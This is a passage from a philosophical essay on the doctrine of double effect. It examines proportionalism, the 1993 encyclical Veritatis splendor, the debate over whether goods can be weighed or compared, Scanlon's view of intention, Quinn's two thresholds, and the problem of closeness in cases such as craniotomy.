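Critics also argue that nobody can do the weighing that proportionalism requires. Connery asks how much weight an agent should give to an evil that is only remotely possible, or to one that will occur only if other causes contribute. A proportionalist must settle such questions for every foreseen effect before judging the act. The title of Ramsey's 1978 reply to McCormick, *Incommensurability and Indeterminacy in Moral Choice*, names the difficulty. If goods have no common measure, there may be no fact about which weighs more.

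Vacek concedes that the theory of value is the most underdeveloped part of proportionalism, and he regrets that its supporters use metaphors of quantity, since "values are not added like dollars and cents". But he points out that people judge well enough whether to cross a busy street without a theory of how to weigh risks. He thinks such judgments require wisdom and compassion more than calculation. This reasonably answers the charge that weighing is impossible, but it helps less when two wise and compassionate people disagree.

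Proportionalists also reply, more pointedly, that anyone who uses double effect must weigh harms against benefits too. A commander who plans to bomb an arms factory has to compare the civilian deaths with the military gain, whichever theory he holds. McCormick thought that Gerald Kelly, whose manual asked whether the good effect outweighs the harmful one, needed only "a few minor analytic moves" to become a proportionalist.

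Connery anticipated this reply. He argued that the weighing is secondary in the traditional doctrine. In his view, the reason has to be serious only to ensure that the agent intends the good effect rather than the harm, and Gury added the condition for this purpose. But Gury's first edition simply required that the good effect compensate for the bad. Connery's answer also doesn't work for the kidney stone case, where the dose is wrong even though the doctor wants only to stop the pain and the doctor's intention needs no safeguard. If Connery insisted that such a poor reason must mean a bad intention, he would be close to Knauer's view.

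The difficulty of weighing helps the critics less than they supposed. If a death cannot be compared with a benefit, the proportionality condition fails in the traditional doctrine as well. The critics do have less weighing to do, because they can reject an act that fails the intention test without comparing anything.

### The encyclical of 1993

Pope John Paul II condemned proportionalism in the encyclical *Veritatis splendor*. In a passage that Cavanaugh quotes, the pope defends "the existence of intrinsic evil in given human acts" and rejects theories that deny it. The encyclical teaches that some kinds of act are wrong because of what the person chooses to do, and that no further purpose or good result can make them right. Cavanaugh reads the encyclical as defending St Paul's rule that one may not do evil so that good may come of it, a rule he thinks every form of proportionalism denies.

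Many proportionalists protested that the pope had misunderstood them, since they had never said that people may do what is morally wrong for a good purpose. A group that included Janssens published a reply, *The Splendor of Accuracy*, the next year. Vacek had written in 1985 that proportionalists can call a particular act intrinsically evil if they judge it together with its intention and circumstances. Knauer also kept St Paul's rule, but Connery had objected that on such a view the rule becomes circular, because it forbids only means that lack a good enough end to justify them.

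Knauer's example of torture is the best answer to this charge. He argues that torturing a terrorist and learning where he has hidden a bomb are two separate acts, because the prisoner has to give in before the torturer learns anything. He thinks the torture, as a deliberate attempt to break someone's will, contradicts itself and is therefore wrong whatever the torturer hopes to do with the information. So the rule does forbid using one wrong act to make a good one possible, but only if Knauer can say where one act ends and the next begins. A defender who points a gun at an attacker and orders him to leave also gets what she wants only if he gives in, and few people would call her threat wrong.

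The encyclical's examples of intrinsically evil acts include torture and mutilation. The pope and Knauer agree about torture. Mutilation is a more awkward example, because Catholic surgeons may amputate a gangrenous leg. Anyone who condemns an act as "mutilation" has already excluded such operations from the term, and the obvious reason for excluding them is that they save the patient's life. Defenders of the encyclical can answer that moralists settled this question once, for surgery as a kind of act, and that this does not justify reopening every other prohibition.

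The proportionalists stated the value judgment openly and made every verdict depend on it. Their opponents also relied on it, but limited the cases in which people may make it. In their view, a surgeon may weigh a leg against a life, and a commander may weigh the harm to civilians near an arms factory against the importance of destroying it. But a surgeon who could save five patients with one man's organs may not weigh their lives against his.

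## Can proportion be judged if goods have no common measure?

Germain Grisez, Joseph Boyle and the Oxford legal philosopher John Finnis rejected proportionalism partly because they thought nobody could do the weighing it calls for. They held that goods such as life, knowledge and friendship are incommensurable, meaning that they cannot be ranked or added up on a common scale. Incommensurability would seem to rule out the proportionality condition of double effect too, but they kept the condition and interpreted it as something other than weighing.

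### The basic goods

Ask someone why she entered a contest, and she may say that she wants the prize. Ask why she wants the prize, and she will have some further reason. Sooner or later she will give a reason that needs no other, such as staying healthy or understanding something. Grisez, Boyle and Finnis (1987), in *Practical Principles, Moral Truth, and Ultimate Ends*, used this method to identify seven basic goods:

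- life, including health and safety
- knowledge and the experience of beauty
- skill in work and play
- harmony with other people, as in friendship
- inner peace
- consistency between a person's conscience and conduct
- harmony with God or some other source of meaning beyond humanity

Grisez later added marriage, as Porter (1996) notes in *"Direct" and "Indirect" in Grisez's Moral Theory*. Money is not on the list because people want it only for the sake of other things.

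The three argued that no basic good is better than another. Knowledge and friendship could be measured against each other only if they were the same kind of thing or were both valuable for the sake of something more basic. In either case they would not be separate basic goods. The same problem can arise within a single good. A beach holiday and a mountain holiday may both offer rest and play, but each has an appeal the other lacks.

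They accepted some comparisons. Finnis agreed that killing is worse than wounding, and that a happy village is better off five minutes before a hurricane than five minutes after. He denied only that such comparisons can settle a choice between options that each offer something different.

### The argument from free choice

Suppose you find two flats at the same rent that differ only in that one has an extra room. You have no reason to take the smaller one. Grisez and his colleagues would say that you do not face a real choice, because you would no longer consider the smaller flat, but that you would face one if it were closer to your mother.

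They turned this into an argument against weighing. A proportionalist claims to help people choose by showing which option promises the greater good. But if one option held all the value of the others and more, nobody would have any reason to pick the others, so weighing could identify the greater good only when there was no choice left to make.

Two critics replied with the case of Jane, a utilitarian who judges that giving her money to the poor would do more good than buying a second house, but buys the house anyway. Boyle, Grisez and Finnis (1990) answered in *Incoherence and Consequentialism (or Proportionalism)* that Jane might do this on impulse, against all her reasons. But if she has a reason, such as family holidays that would bring her closer to her husband and children, then the house offers a benefit that the gift does not. They concluded that the two options are then simply different,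 and the gift is not a greater good without qualification.

The argument that different goods can't be ranked is weak in its definition of "greater". Under that definition, a greater good includes whatever it is greater than, as ten pounds includes five. But people who think a child's life matters more than a round of golf do not mean that saving the child includes finishing the round. A golfer who stops to rescue a child loses the rest of his game. He can have a reason to keep playing and still know that it is much weaker than his reason to save the child. The argument shows that an option can be ruled out when another includes everything good about it, but not that reasons for different things can never be ranked.

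In *Incommensurability, Incomparability and Prudence*, the philosopher Robert Koons raises a similar objection. He says that any rational person can see that preserving a young child's life is worth more than trivial play. He adds that even if people could choose freely only between options that nobody can rank, it would follow only that some options cannot be ranked. Many everyday choices might not be free in the required sense. People might also be free because they can attend to some features of an option and ignore others, and so fail to notice which option is better.

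Koons agrees with Grisez and his colleagues that goods have no common unit, but points out that people can rank things without a unit. A woman may be sure that A is better than B and B better than C without knowing by how much. A ranking like this is often no help when there is risk. Suppose she must choose between B for certain and a gamble that gives her A with probability *r* and C otherwise. On the usual rule, the gamble is better only if

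*r* × value(A) + (1 − *r*) × value(C) > value(B),

and she cannot work this out from the order alone. Commanders and doctors nearly always act under risk. If Koons is right, they cannot calculate what is proportionate, but they can still recognise that some losses are far too great for what they would gain.

McCormick answered instead that people do compare such goods, in fear and trembling, whenever they decide to go to war for their freedom. Grisez replied in *Christian Moral Principles* that this comparison comes too late. Once people have chosen war, they regard it as a lesser evil than losing their liberty, but a method of moral judgment is supposed to guide them before they choose.

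### Proportion as fairness and commitment

Grisez and his colleagues, like Knauer, thought that every choice gives up some good, so they limited their absolute ban to intended harm. They thought nobody could justify an exception to this ban by pointing to a larger benefit, because there is no scale on which the benefit would be larger. They needed some other standard for side effects.

Melissa Moschella (2023) proposes in *Contextualizing, Clarifying, and Defending the Doctrine of Double Effect* that a person may accept as a side effect a harm that she may never intend if, and only if, accepting it violates no other moral norm. The norms most likely to matter are fairness and what Moschella calls the vocation principle, under which a person's reasonable commitments determine which goods she should put first. Grisez had earlier given an example of unfairness, in which a physician accepts harsh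 side effects for his patients that he would never accept for his own family. The physician intends no harm, but because he is partial, he lacks a proportionate reason.

Moschella applies the test of fairness to an air raid on a tiny munitions factory of no particular strategic importance in the middle of a crowded city. The bombing would kill civilians, though nobody would intend their deaths. She thinks the raid would be wrong because it would be unfair to them, and she argues this from the Golden Rule. The attackers should ask whether they would still bomb the factory if it stood next to a camp holding their own captured soldiers, or if the people in the city were their own citizens. If not, they are treating the civilians unfairly.

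This test works well against a commander who cares less about foreigners than about his own side. But a fanatical commander who would bomb the factory even with his own soldiers next door passes it, and most people would think even worse of him. Moschella could accuse him of the "wanton disregard" for civilian lives that she sees in the original raid. To support that charge, though, she would have to say that a tiny factory is not worth so many lives.

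In her second case, a bystander can turn a trolley away from five people towards one. If the bystander knows nothing about any of them, Moschella accepts that the choice depends only on numbers. Saving the five secures all the value of saving one and more, so turning the trolley is the only option that makes sense. She thinks numbers are no longer enough once the bystander knows who the people are, for example that the one is the bystander's eight-year-old daughter or that the five are escaped murderers.

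Moschella says that people may give their families priority up to a point, because family ties create special obligations. A father who leaves the switch alone may therefore be acting fairly. This view is closer to what most people believe than simply counting lives. But she does not say where the limit lies, or whether he could still leave the switch alone if five hundred people were on the other track.

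On Moschella's account, numbers decide whom to save only while the people are unknown, which is also odd. If you learn the names and occupations of all six strangers, her account implies that you are dealing with particular lives that no scale can rank. Yet the case for saving the five seems as strong as before. She could say that fairness still favours the five, but then fairness would involve counting.

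Moschella gives a more ordinary case, in which she turns down a dinner invitation from friends to spend the evening working on her paper. Her friends may feel neglected, so some damage to the friendship is a side effect of her work. She thinks she has a proportionate reason if she is being reasonably faithful to her profession, but not if she is acting from "a fanatical obsession with professional excellence".

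Her approach has an advantage over weighing here. A scholar with a deadline tomorrow and a scholar with a free month may rightly answer the same invitation differently, and neither has to work out how much friendship an article is worth. Koons objects that commitments cannot settle such choices, because Finnis allows people to change their priorities. If a scholar can drop her commitment whenever she likes, it hardly binds her tonight. This objection is fair for a private project but less convincing for commitments such as marriage or the care of a sick parent, where other people rely on the person who made them. Even so, the scholar cannot tell from her commitment when loyalty to it becomes fanaticism. If one of the friends had just lost his wife, staying at home to write would look much worse, although her commitments to her profession would be the same.

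### Has the condition become the rest of ethics?

On Moschella's reading, a person may accept a side effect unless accepting it would be wrong. This seems to leave the judgment to the rest of ethics rather than add a condition specific to double effect. Moschella acknowledges that her formula may seem to lack a real proportionality condition, but she replies that it is equivalent to requiring "proportionate moral reasons" and makes clearer what such reasons are.

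The equivalence does not help much, because if one wording is empty, so is the other. Her list of the norms that usually matter does help, though she does not claim it is complete. Gury's 1874 text had a similar structure, since it excused agents if no virtue obliged them to refrain from acting. Moschella would also say that double effect was never meant to stand alone. She argues that it makes sense only within a moral theory like hers, and compares critics who examine it in isolation to someone who comes across Newton's second law without knowing any physics.

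This is a good defence of the doctrine, but it means that nobody can use double effect to judge whether a side effect is acceptable without already knowing what the other norms require. Those norms would have to rule out the lethal dose of morphine for kidney stones. The patient who gets the relief is also the one who dies, so the doctor is not favouring one person over another. Moschella would presumably condemn the dose for giving one good arbitrary priority over another. But calling the priority arbitrary here, and not when the patient is already dying in severe pain, requires a judgment of how much each patient's relief is worth.

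### What the Golden Rule takes for granted

The legal scholar R. George Wright argued against the natural law theorist Robert George (1992) that if no scale ranks the goods, people can never have a conclusive reason to choose one over another. He argued that someone who believes in incommensurability has no conclusive moral reason to interrupt his coffee to rescue someone. Moschella follows George's answer, which uses the case of a golfer who sees a child drowning in a water hazard. The value of play gives the golfer a reason to finish his round, so playing on would be intelligible. It would still be wrong, because the Golden Rule gives him a higher-order reason that defeats his reason to play.

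The golfer is right to stop his game to save the drowning child. But the Golden Rule supports this only because, in the child's place, he would care far more about being rescued than about a stranger's game. If the child had merely dropped a toy in the water, he might reasonably finish his putt first. He needs some sense of how much each loss matters before he can apply the rule.

Finnis (1990), in *Natural Law and Legal Reasoning*, concedes that applying the Golden Rule presupposes a comparison of benefits and burdens "which reason is impotent to commensurate". In his account, people make the comparison by noticing how they feel about different burdens. Reason then requires them to be impartial and not impose on others what they would refuse to bear themselves. Grisez had made the same distinction, holding that emotions settle what people do not want done to them, while the moral "ought"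 comes from the norm of fairness.

Koons doubts that feelings can do this. A person may be most attracted to one option, expect the most pleasure from another and expect the least regret from a third. He also thinks feelings guide people only as evidence of what is really good for them. If one burden is not really worse than another, the feeling that it is worse is an illusion, and a poor basis for deciding what to impose on others. Grisez later wrote in *Difficult Moral Questions* that conscientious people use the Golden Rule to educate their feelings, so that those feelings support a reasonable judgment. This makes feelings less arbitrary, but it also suggests that some feelings about burdens are more reasonable than others, which is close to Koons's view.

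For whole communities, Finnis relies on decisions instead of feelings. He argues that exposing others to the risks of driving faster than ten miles an hour is fair in his community because its customs and laws treat those risks as acceptable. He thinks a community could also reasonably choose a limit of ten miles an hour and accept the drawbacks. But he thinks it would be unreasonable for a man who drives at sixty to complain, when another car hits him, that the other driver was doing more than ten.

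That explains how a driver can act fairly under an existing rule, but not how the community should have chosen the rule, even though it accepted many deaths as a side effect when it allowed faster traffic. Grisez had told McCormick that a comparison made in the act of choosing comes too late to guide the choice, and the same is true here. Finnis adds that the community still has some guidance. Human life always counts as a reason, and the community can consider how quickly drivers react and which other dangers it tolerates. These considerations might rule out an absurdly high limit, but they leave a wide range of possible limits.

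So Finnis and Grisez can consistently say that people judge proportion without rationally weighing the goods. But the judgment still depends on somebody's sense of what matters, through feelings or earlier decisions.

### Does fairness turn into a demand for the best outcome?

Stephen Kershnar and Robert Kelly raise a different worry in *The Right-Based Criticism of the Doctrine of Double Effect*. They discuss a version of the doctrine on which a right act must bring about a desirable result. They think this requirement should perhaps include a proportionality condition, but they see a problem in filling it out "without it becoming an optimality condition", that is, a demand for the best outcome.

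One of Kershnar and Kelly's cases, which resembles Kaczor's woman with five attackers, shows why it would be a problem to permit an act only when its outcome is best. A motorcycle gang attacks a teenage woman, who can defend herself only by shooting to kill. Some of the attackers give rare blood every week, and five small children will die without it. The woman may not shoot under that rule, but Kershnar and Kelly think that she plainly may.

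Moschella replies that her critics have assumed that proportion must be a utilitarian calculation. She points out that they mention a moderate version of double effect, closer to her own, which leaves room for desert, fairness or rights. Her reply succeeds in the case of the gang, because the woman does not treat the children unfairly by refusing to submit to rape for their sake, even if more people die as a result. The scholar who stays at home also does not have to show that writing was the best possible use of her evening.

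Another of Kershnar and Kelly's cases is harder for Moschella. Two lifeguards are driving to save five people from drowning when they find an unconscious man lying across the road. They cannot get past without running him over and killing him, and if they stop to help him, the five will drown. Kershnar and Kelly think the lifeguards must stop. The man's death would not help to save anyone, so driving on passes the intention test, and whether it is permissible depends on proportion. If the lifeguards apply the Golden Rule from the man's position, they will stop, but they may well drive on if they apply it from the position of any of the swimmers, and the rule includes no method for combining these answers.

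If all six are strangers, Moschella's reasoning about the trolley seems to imply that driving on is the only option that makes sense, because five people live and one dies. That would require choosing the best outcome, at least when one knows nothing about the people involved. She could reply that it is unfair to make the one man die for the other five, much as she says it is unfair to push the man off the bridge. But then she would have to explain why it is fair to turn the trolley onto the one person on the side track.

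### What each judge has to know

Someone who judges proportion by weighing outcomes needs a list of the possible outcomes, the probability of each, and a number for how good or bad each would be. She could then judge the air raid without knowing anything about the commander, unless his character or promises affected the outcomes.

To apply Moschella's reading, which requires no such numbers, a person has to know who would suffer the harm and who would benefit, what the agent has promised and to whom, which other moral norms apply, and which burdens the agent would accept in the other people's place. If Finnis is right, a person cannot learn the last of these from any description of the outcomes, however complete. Two commanders with the same maps and casualty estimates could both apply the Golden Rule honestly and still disagree about the raid, because one would accept greater risks for his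 own people.

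## Which condition decides whether a foreseen harm is permitted?

Two commanders can agree on every fact about a raid and still disagree about whether to fly it. Their disagreement is not about intentions, because neither wants the civilians to die or needs their deaths for the raid to succeed. It follows from the definitions that the same is true whenever people disagree about a side effect.

1. A side effect is by definition neither the agent's end nor a means, so every harm that is a side effect passes the intention test.
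2. People may cause some harmful side effects but not others.
3. So the intention test cannot be what separates the side effects people may cause from those they may not.

Whether a foreseen harm is permitted must depend on the proportionality condition, the duty to minimise harm, or the condition that the act not be wrong in itself. The last condition rules out some side effects. If a landlord burns down his house for the insurance money, knowing that a lodger is asleep inside, he commits arson, which is wrong even apart from the harm to the lodger. But most cases of double effect start with an act that is innocent in itself, such as giving a painkiller or destroying an arms factory.

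A defender of the doctrine can accept all this. Moschella thinks that people constantly use double effect without noticing, because nearly every choice damages some good and the damage is so obviously a side effect. In those cases, she writes, "the moral analysis is really about proportionality". Roughley, a critic of the doctrine, calls the fourth condition uncontroversial in *The Double Failure of 'Double Effect'* and concentrates on the other three. Hardly anyone denies that a harm needs a good enough reason, but Knauer, Grisez and their opponents disagreed about what makes a reason good enough.

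### Two doses of morphine

Suppose one doctor gives a dying patient a risky dose of morphine, and another gives a lethal dose to a patient with kidney stones. Both pass the intention test because they intend only to relieve pain. In practice a smaller dose would help with kidney stones, so the second doctor breaches the duty to minimise harm. If nothing weaker worked, the only objection to the dose would be that the relief doesn't justify the loss of the patient's life.

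Even the duty to minimise harm involves some judgment of value. Suppose the first doctor could halve the risk to the dying patient by leaving him in moderate pain. Whether she has to do so depends on how much pain it is reasonable to leave him in. Walzer's version of the duty may require agents to give up some of the benefit, so they have to decide how much.

In practice, a doctor who carefully adjusts the dose of pain relief usually doesn't hasten the patient's death, and so has no death to justify. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites research reviews by Susan Anderson Fohr in 1998 and by Nigel Sykes and Andrew Thorns in 2003 to counter the myth that pain relief hastens death.

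Learning that the myth is false can change what a doctor should do without changing what she intends. A doctor who believes the myth will think she needs a reason grave enough to risk a death, when she needs only enough reason to accept the drug's ordinary side effects.

Doctors also need the patient's consent. Two women may have the same illness and the same pain, but one asks for more morphine while the other refuses it because she wants to be alert when her son arrives. The doctor may give the larger dose only to the first. According to the encyclopedia's entry, it is doubtful that consent belongs under proportionality, if proportionality means a doctor's weighing of harms and benefits. One could widen the condition to cover consent, as Moschella widens it to cover fairness. Either way, the doctor's intentions don't explain why the larger dose is permitted for only one of the women.

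American law shows the same division of labour. In *Vacco v. Quill* (1997), patients and doctors challenged New York's ban on assisted suicide. They argued that helping with a suicide was essentially the same as giving dying patients pain relief that hastened death, which doctors in the state could already do. The Supreme Court replied that the law distinguishes what people do "because of" a result from what they do "in spite of" it. According to *In Incognito* (Lyons, 2005), this was the first time American law explicitly relied on double effect.

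The Court's distinction may justify a state in allowing pain relief while banning assisted suicide, but it does not settle which pain relief a doctor may give. A report for the American Medical Association, which Lyons quotes, came closer by allowing doctors to "gradually increase the appropriate medication" even if the medication might depress a patient's breathing and cause death. Raising the dose gradually keeps the risk down, but the doctor still has to judge which dose is appropriate.

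### Does the condition justify anything?

Nancy Davis in 1984 and Alison McIntyre in 2001 used this point to criticize the doctrine itself. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they argue that the proportionality condition is too vague to justify a harm, because it requires only that the good outweigh the bad or that there be sufficient reason. Once someone states the specific principle that makes a certain kind of harm acceptable, that principle alone justifies the harm.

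Suppose a parent throws a child from the window of a burning building, knowing that the fall may be fatal. A supporter of double effect would say that the parent intends the rescue and only foresees the possible death. A more specific explanation is that it can be right to expose someone to one risk to save that same person from a greater one. This explains why a surgeon may perform a dangerous operation on a patient who would otherwise die, and why the parent may not throw the child out to escape smoke from a burnt dinner. The encyclopedia adds that the parent does intend to expose the child to the risk of the fall, since that is how the parent hopes to prevent a certain death. So it is hard to see what the distinction between intending and foreseeing adds to the explanation.

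If Davis and McIntyre are right, the proportionality condition requires a value judgment but does not supply one. That is compatible with the argument from the definitions, which shows only that the intention test cannot supply that judgment either. Moschella, who reads the condition as a reference to other moral norms, could still call the condition useful because it reminds an agent with innocent intentions that she has more to consider.

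### Scanlon on permissibility

T. M. Scanlon, in *Moral Dimensions* (2008), gave a different reason for setting intention aside. He argued that an agent's intention bears on how well she deliberated but does not in itself determine whether her act is permissible. In an example that Moschella quotes, a man promises to sell you his house and then sells it to someone who offers more. Scanlon thinks the sale was wrong because it broke the promise, and that the man's selfishness was a fault in how he decided rather than what made the sale wrong.

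In *Reconsidering Double Effect*, the legal scholar Michael Dorf explains that Scanlon would have a doctor who is considering a lethal dose of sedative ask whether the relief of pain justifies the death, rather than examine her own intentions.

Scanlon explains the two bomber cases with a principle about war that does not mention intention. Deadly force is permissible only if it can be expected to bring a military advantage, such as destroying enemy soldiers or weapons. The harm to civilians must also be as small as that advantage allows, and proportional to the advantage's importance. Terror bombing fails the first requirement, because frightening the population by killing civilians is not a military advantage in this sense.

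Moschella replies that this begs the question. If killing civilians would end the war sooner, Scanlon needs to explain why that does not count as a military advantage. Scanlon admits that he assumed the principle instead of defending it, and says he wanted only to show that one can state it without making permissibility depend on intent. But if the principle excludes this advantage because the bomber would gain it by killing civilians, it still relies on the distinction between means and side effects.

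Scanlon might still accept a version of the doctrine in which our moral reasons don't depend on our intentions. Nye looks for such a version in *Objective Double Effect and the Avoidance of Narcissism*, and calls versions that do make our reasons depend on our intentions "subjective". For example, a commander can ask whether a plan works only if civilians die. This question is about the plan, so she doesn't have to examine her own motives to answer it.

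Dorf tests Scanlon's view with two generals who order the same raid on a munitions factory. Both have the same legal advice and expect the same civilian deaths. General A regrets the deaths. General B is a secret sadist who orders the raid because civilians will die. He would never order a raid without a military purpose, because he fears prosecution. On Scanlon's view, the raid is permissible in both cases and B is simply a worse man. Dorf finds this unpersuasive, since he does not see how an act can be permissible and still make someone blameworthy.

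But people often blame someone for doing a permissible thing for a vile reason, such as visiting a sick aunt only to get into her will. Suppose an officer finds B's diary an hour before take-off. She should have him removed, but if the raid was justified that morning, his diary is no reason to call it off. Dorf himself grants that it would be odd for people deciding what to do to examine their motives instead of asking whether the act is justified. The case of the generals supports Scanlon's view of motives, but it doesn't settle the case of the bombers, because the generals share the same plan while the bombers' plans differ.

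### Equal harms, different verdicts

The argument from the definitions is about harms that have already passed the intention test. Defenders' best reply is that people also use the test to decide which harms pass. Suppose the terror bomber and the tactical bomber each kill 200 civilians and shorten the war by a month. Weighing the deaths against the shorter war must give the same result for both. Yet most people condemn the terror bomber and accept the tactical one, so they cannot be relying on that comparison alone.

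On this view, the intention and proportionality conditions serve different purposes. Shaw (2012), in *Double Effect in Beauchamp and Childress*, describes intention as the key to whether an agent is breaking a moral rule such as "do not kill". The tactical bomber does not break this rule, as the terror bomber does, but he still needs a good enough reason to bomb.

A critic might answer that being used for someone else's purposes is itself a harm, so the terror bomber does more harm with the same number of deaths. That critic would be including the difference between means and side effects when weighing the harms, and so would be conceding that the difference matters.

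Moschella's treatment of the man on the bridge is a harder problem for the reply. She thinks that someone who pushes him into the trolley's path does not intend his death, because his body stops the trolley and the plan would succeed even if he survived. She counts his death as a side effect and condemns the push because it is unfair to force him to save the others. If she is right, turning the trolley and pushing the man both pass the intention test. The numbers are the same, but the two acts differ in fairness, which she places under the proportionality condition. So when people judge two cases with equal numbers differently, this shows that they are not just comparing totals, but it does not show that they are responding to intention.

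### What happens when only the intention differs?

Steinhoff (2018) argues in *The Secret to the Success of the Doctrine of Double Effect* that the standard pairs are useless as evidence because they do not keep everything else equal. The bombers, for instance, attack different targets, and the loss of an arms factory may go on hurting the enemy after the fear of an air raid has worn off. He thinks properly matched cases undermine the doctrine.

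In one of Steinhoff's pairs of cases, a private person with a just cause throws a grenade at a spot in front of a pedestrian. In the first version he intends the pedestrian to die, and in the second he only foresees the death. Steinhoff finds no difference in how justifiable the two throws are. Moschella sees one but suggests that others miss it because the case leaves out what the cause is, why the grenade has to land there, and why nobody could warn the pedestrian. Without these details, readers may well think both throws are wrong because neither has a proportionate reason.

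Steinhoff's *Wild Goose Chase* (2018) discusses two arsonists invented by the legal philosopher Alexander Sarch. Someone pays Alan to burn down a house, and he knows that a person inside will die. Someone pays Bobby to kill the person by burning down the house. Both men regret the death but care more about the money. Steinhoff thinks they are equally culpable.

Moschella agrees about the arsonists but denies that they are a problem for double effect, because callousness about a side effect can be as bad as intending a harm. Her answer succeeds because money justifies neither death, so both men would be guilty whatever difference intention made. To test whether intention can make a permissible act wrong, we need a pair of cases in which at least one act is permissible.

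Moschella compares two versions of a case in which a bystander can turn a trolley away from five people and onto a local politician whose policies he thinks are harmful. In the first, he acts only to save the five. In the second, he also intends to kill the politician so that her policies will end. Moschella thinks the first act is right and the second is wrong. She asks the reader to imagine what the bystander could honestly tell the politician's widower, who would surely care whether his wife's death had been part of the plan.

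The widower would care about the bystander's motives, but Scanlon can explain this too, since those motives show what sort of man the bystander is. Another problem with Moschella's verdict is that it seems to require a bystander to let five people die if he wants the politician dead and cannot rid himself of the wish in the few seconds he has. She could say that he should turn the trolley for the sake of the five alone. But people can choose what to do more easily than they can choose their reasons for doing it.

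McMahan (1994), in *Revising the Doctrine of Double Effect*, gives a pair of cases that more strongly supports the importance of intention. In the first, it starts to rain and you ask your wealthy uncle to run out and close your car windows. You ignore the one-in-a-million chance that lightning will strike him, but it does and he dies. In the second, you send him on the same errand because you want your inheritance and hope lightning will kill him, and it does. The risk and the death are the same, yet McMahan thinks the difference in intention seems to transform the morality of the act. Many people would agree that you do something terrible in the second case. Others would say that you do something harmless for a terrible reason and get what you wanted by chance.

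### Two thresholds

The secular version of double effect that Quinn (1989) defended in *Actions, intentions, and consequences*, with its higher bar for harming people by deliberately involving them in one's plans, allows a closer look at what each condition contributes. One can write it as a rule that an act is permissible only if

benefit ≥ *k* × harm,

where *k* is larger if the agent uses the victims as a means. Quinn gave no formula and no numbers, so those below are purely an illustration. They also assume that one can add up lives, which Grisez and Finnis would dispute for most real choices.

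If *k* is 2 for side effects and 10 for harm as a means, and each bomber will kill 200 civilians, then the tactical bomber needs to save at least 400 lives by shortening the war, and the terror bomber at least 2,000.

| Lives saved by the raid | Tactical bomber (needs 400) | Terror bomber (needs 2,000) |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| 1,000 | Permitted | Forbidden |
| 2,500 | Permitted | Permitted |

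The bombers' intentions make a difference only when a raid would save at least 400 lives but fewer than 2,000, as in the middle row. Below that range both raids are wrong, as both arsons were, and above it both are permissible. If killing civilians as a means is absolutely wrong, as the Catholic tradition holds, then no number of lives saved can justify the terror bomber's raid, and intention makes a difference whenever a raid would save 400 or more.

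The intention test determines which *k* the commander should use, but not how large it is. If *k* for harm as a means were 4 instead of 10, the terror bomber would need to save only 800 lives, and he could go ahead with the raid in the middle row. The test also doesn't determine how much harm the commander will do. If he also counts 800 wounded civilians at half a life each, the harm rises from 200 to 600. The tactical bomber then needs to save 1,200 lives, so the same raid is wrong for him too. The benefit is just as open to dispute, because the commander has to estimate how much sooner the war will end and decide what that is worth.

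The two doctors use the same *k* because both deaths are side effects. Suppose the dying patient has two weeks to live and the morphine carries a 1 per cent risk of killing him at once. His expected loss is about three and a half hours of life, so with *k* at 2 the relief must be worth about seven hours. If the patient with kidney stones would otherwise live for thirty years, the relief would have to be worth sixty years of life. The difference between the doctors comes entirely from the size of the harm and the benefit. Someone still has to decide how many hours of life a fortnight with less pain is worth, and patients will answer differently.

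People's verdicts on particular cases limit the value of *k*. Anyone who would turn the trolley to save five people must set *k* at 5 or less for side effects. If they would not push a man from the bridge to save the five, and his death would be a means, they must set *k* above 5 for harm as a means. Self-defence does not fit these numbers. If a woman may kill five attackers to save herself, and their deaths are side effects, *k* can be no more than one fifth. If she may kill five hundred, it can be no more than one five-hundredth. So *k* for side effects must also depend on whether the victims are innocent, or on what they have done to the person defending herself.

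Even choosing between the two values of *k* requires knowing what rights people have, as well as what the agent plans. When a court summons someone for jury duty, it deliberately involves her in its plans and restricts her liberty, but nobody thinks it needs five times the usual justification. Fischer, Ravizza and Copp (1993), in *Quinn on Double Effect*, give the example of a commander in a justified war who orders his own troops into battle, where some of them die. Quinn avoided applying the stricter standard to such cases by limiting it to acts that would violate someone's rights whatever the agent intended.

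McMahan points out that this restriction leaves Quinn with no answer to the case of the uncle. Asking a man to close some car windows does not violate his rights, so the stricter standard would not apply to the nephew who hopes for lightning. Applying it anyway would make little difference, since ten times a one-in-a-million risk of death is still only one in a hundred thousand. The slightly higher threshold therefore would not explain why the nephew acts wrongly, if he does.

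One might try to work out *k* from the reason why using people is worse than harming them incidentally. Quinn thought that someone who uses people presumes that they are available for his purposes. Steinhoff objects with a case in which a villain will kill ten children unless you slap the innocent man beside you. If you slap him, you use him to save the children, but you need not think he exists for your purposes. You may think that he has a right not to be slapped and that the children's lives override it. You would think the same if the villain had demanded only a slapping movement and the man's face happened to be in the way. Reibetanz (1998), in *A Problem for the Doctrine of Double Effect*, objects that people can also perform some seemingly permissible acts for the reasons Quinn finds objectionable. If such reasons always make an act wrong, Quinn would have to condemn acts that double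 effect is supposed to allow.

Even if Quinn is right that being used is especially bad, that does not settle how many extra lives a commander must save to make up for it. Two people could agree about the terror bomber's plan, including that it will kill 200 people and save 1,000. But if one set *k* at 3 for harm as a means and the other set it at 10, only the first would permit the bombing.

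## Can intention be identified without a value judgment?

To apply a stricter standard to intended harm, a moralist must first know which harms the agent intended. Knauer made a value judgment part of his definition of moral intention. Most other writers on double effect treat intention as a fact about the agent's plan that people can establish before judging whether the agent acted well. Identifying the intention is easy enough with the terror bomber and the tactical bomber, but much harder when a harm is very closely connected to what the agent deliberately does.

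### Harms close to the means

The standard example is craniotomy, as in Foot's case of the woman in labour, where the surgeon crushes the child's skull to save the mother. He could say that he intends only to make the head small enough to pass. The child's death does not help the mother, and the operation would be a complete success if the child survived. Yet it sounds like a trick to say that someone who deliberately crushes a child's skull does not intend to kill the child. Philosophers call this the problem of closeness.

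Asking whether the plan would work without the victim does not help identify intention. Without the child, the mother would be in no danger, so the surgeon gains nothing from the child's presence. By this test the death is a side effect, but Catholic moralists traditionally did not see it as one.

The same problem affects the contrast between removing a cancerous uterus and performing an abortion to save the mother. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Boyle's suggestion that the death of the fetus might be a side effect in both operations, and Nancy Davis's that it might be an intended means in both. To permit only the hysterectomy, a defender of double effect needs a principled way to distinguish the two, and according to the encyclopedia, no proposal has clearly succeeded.

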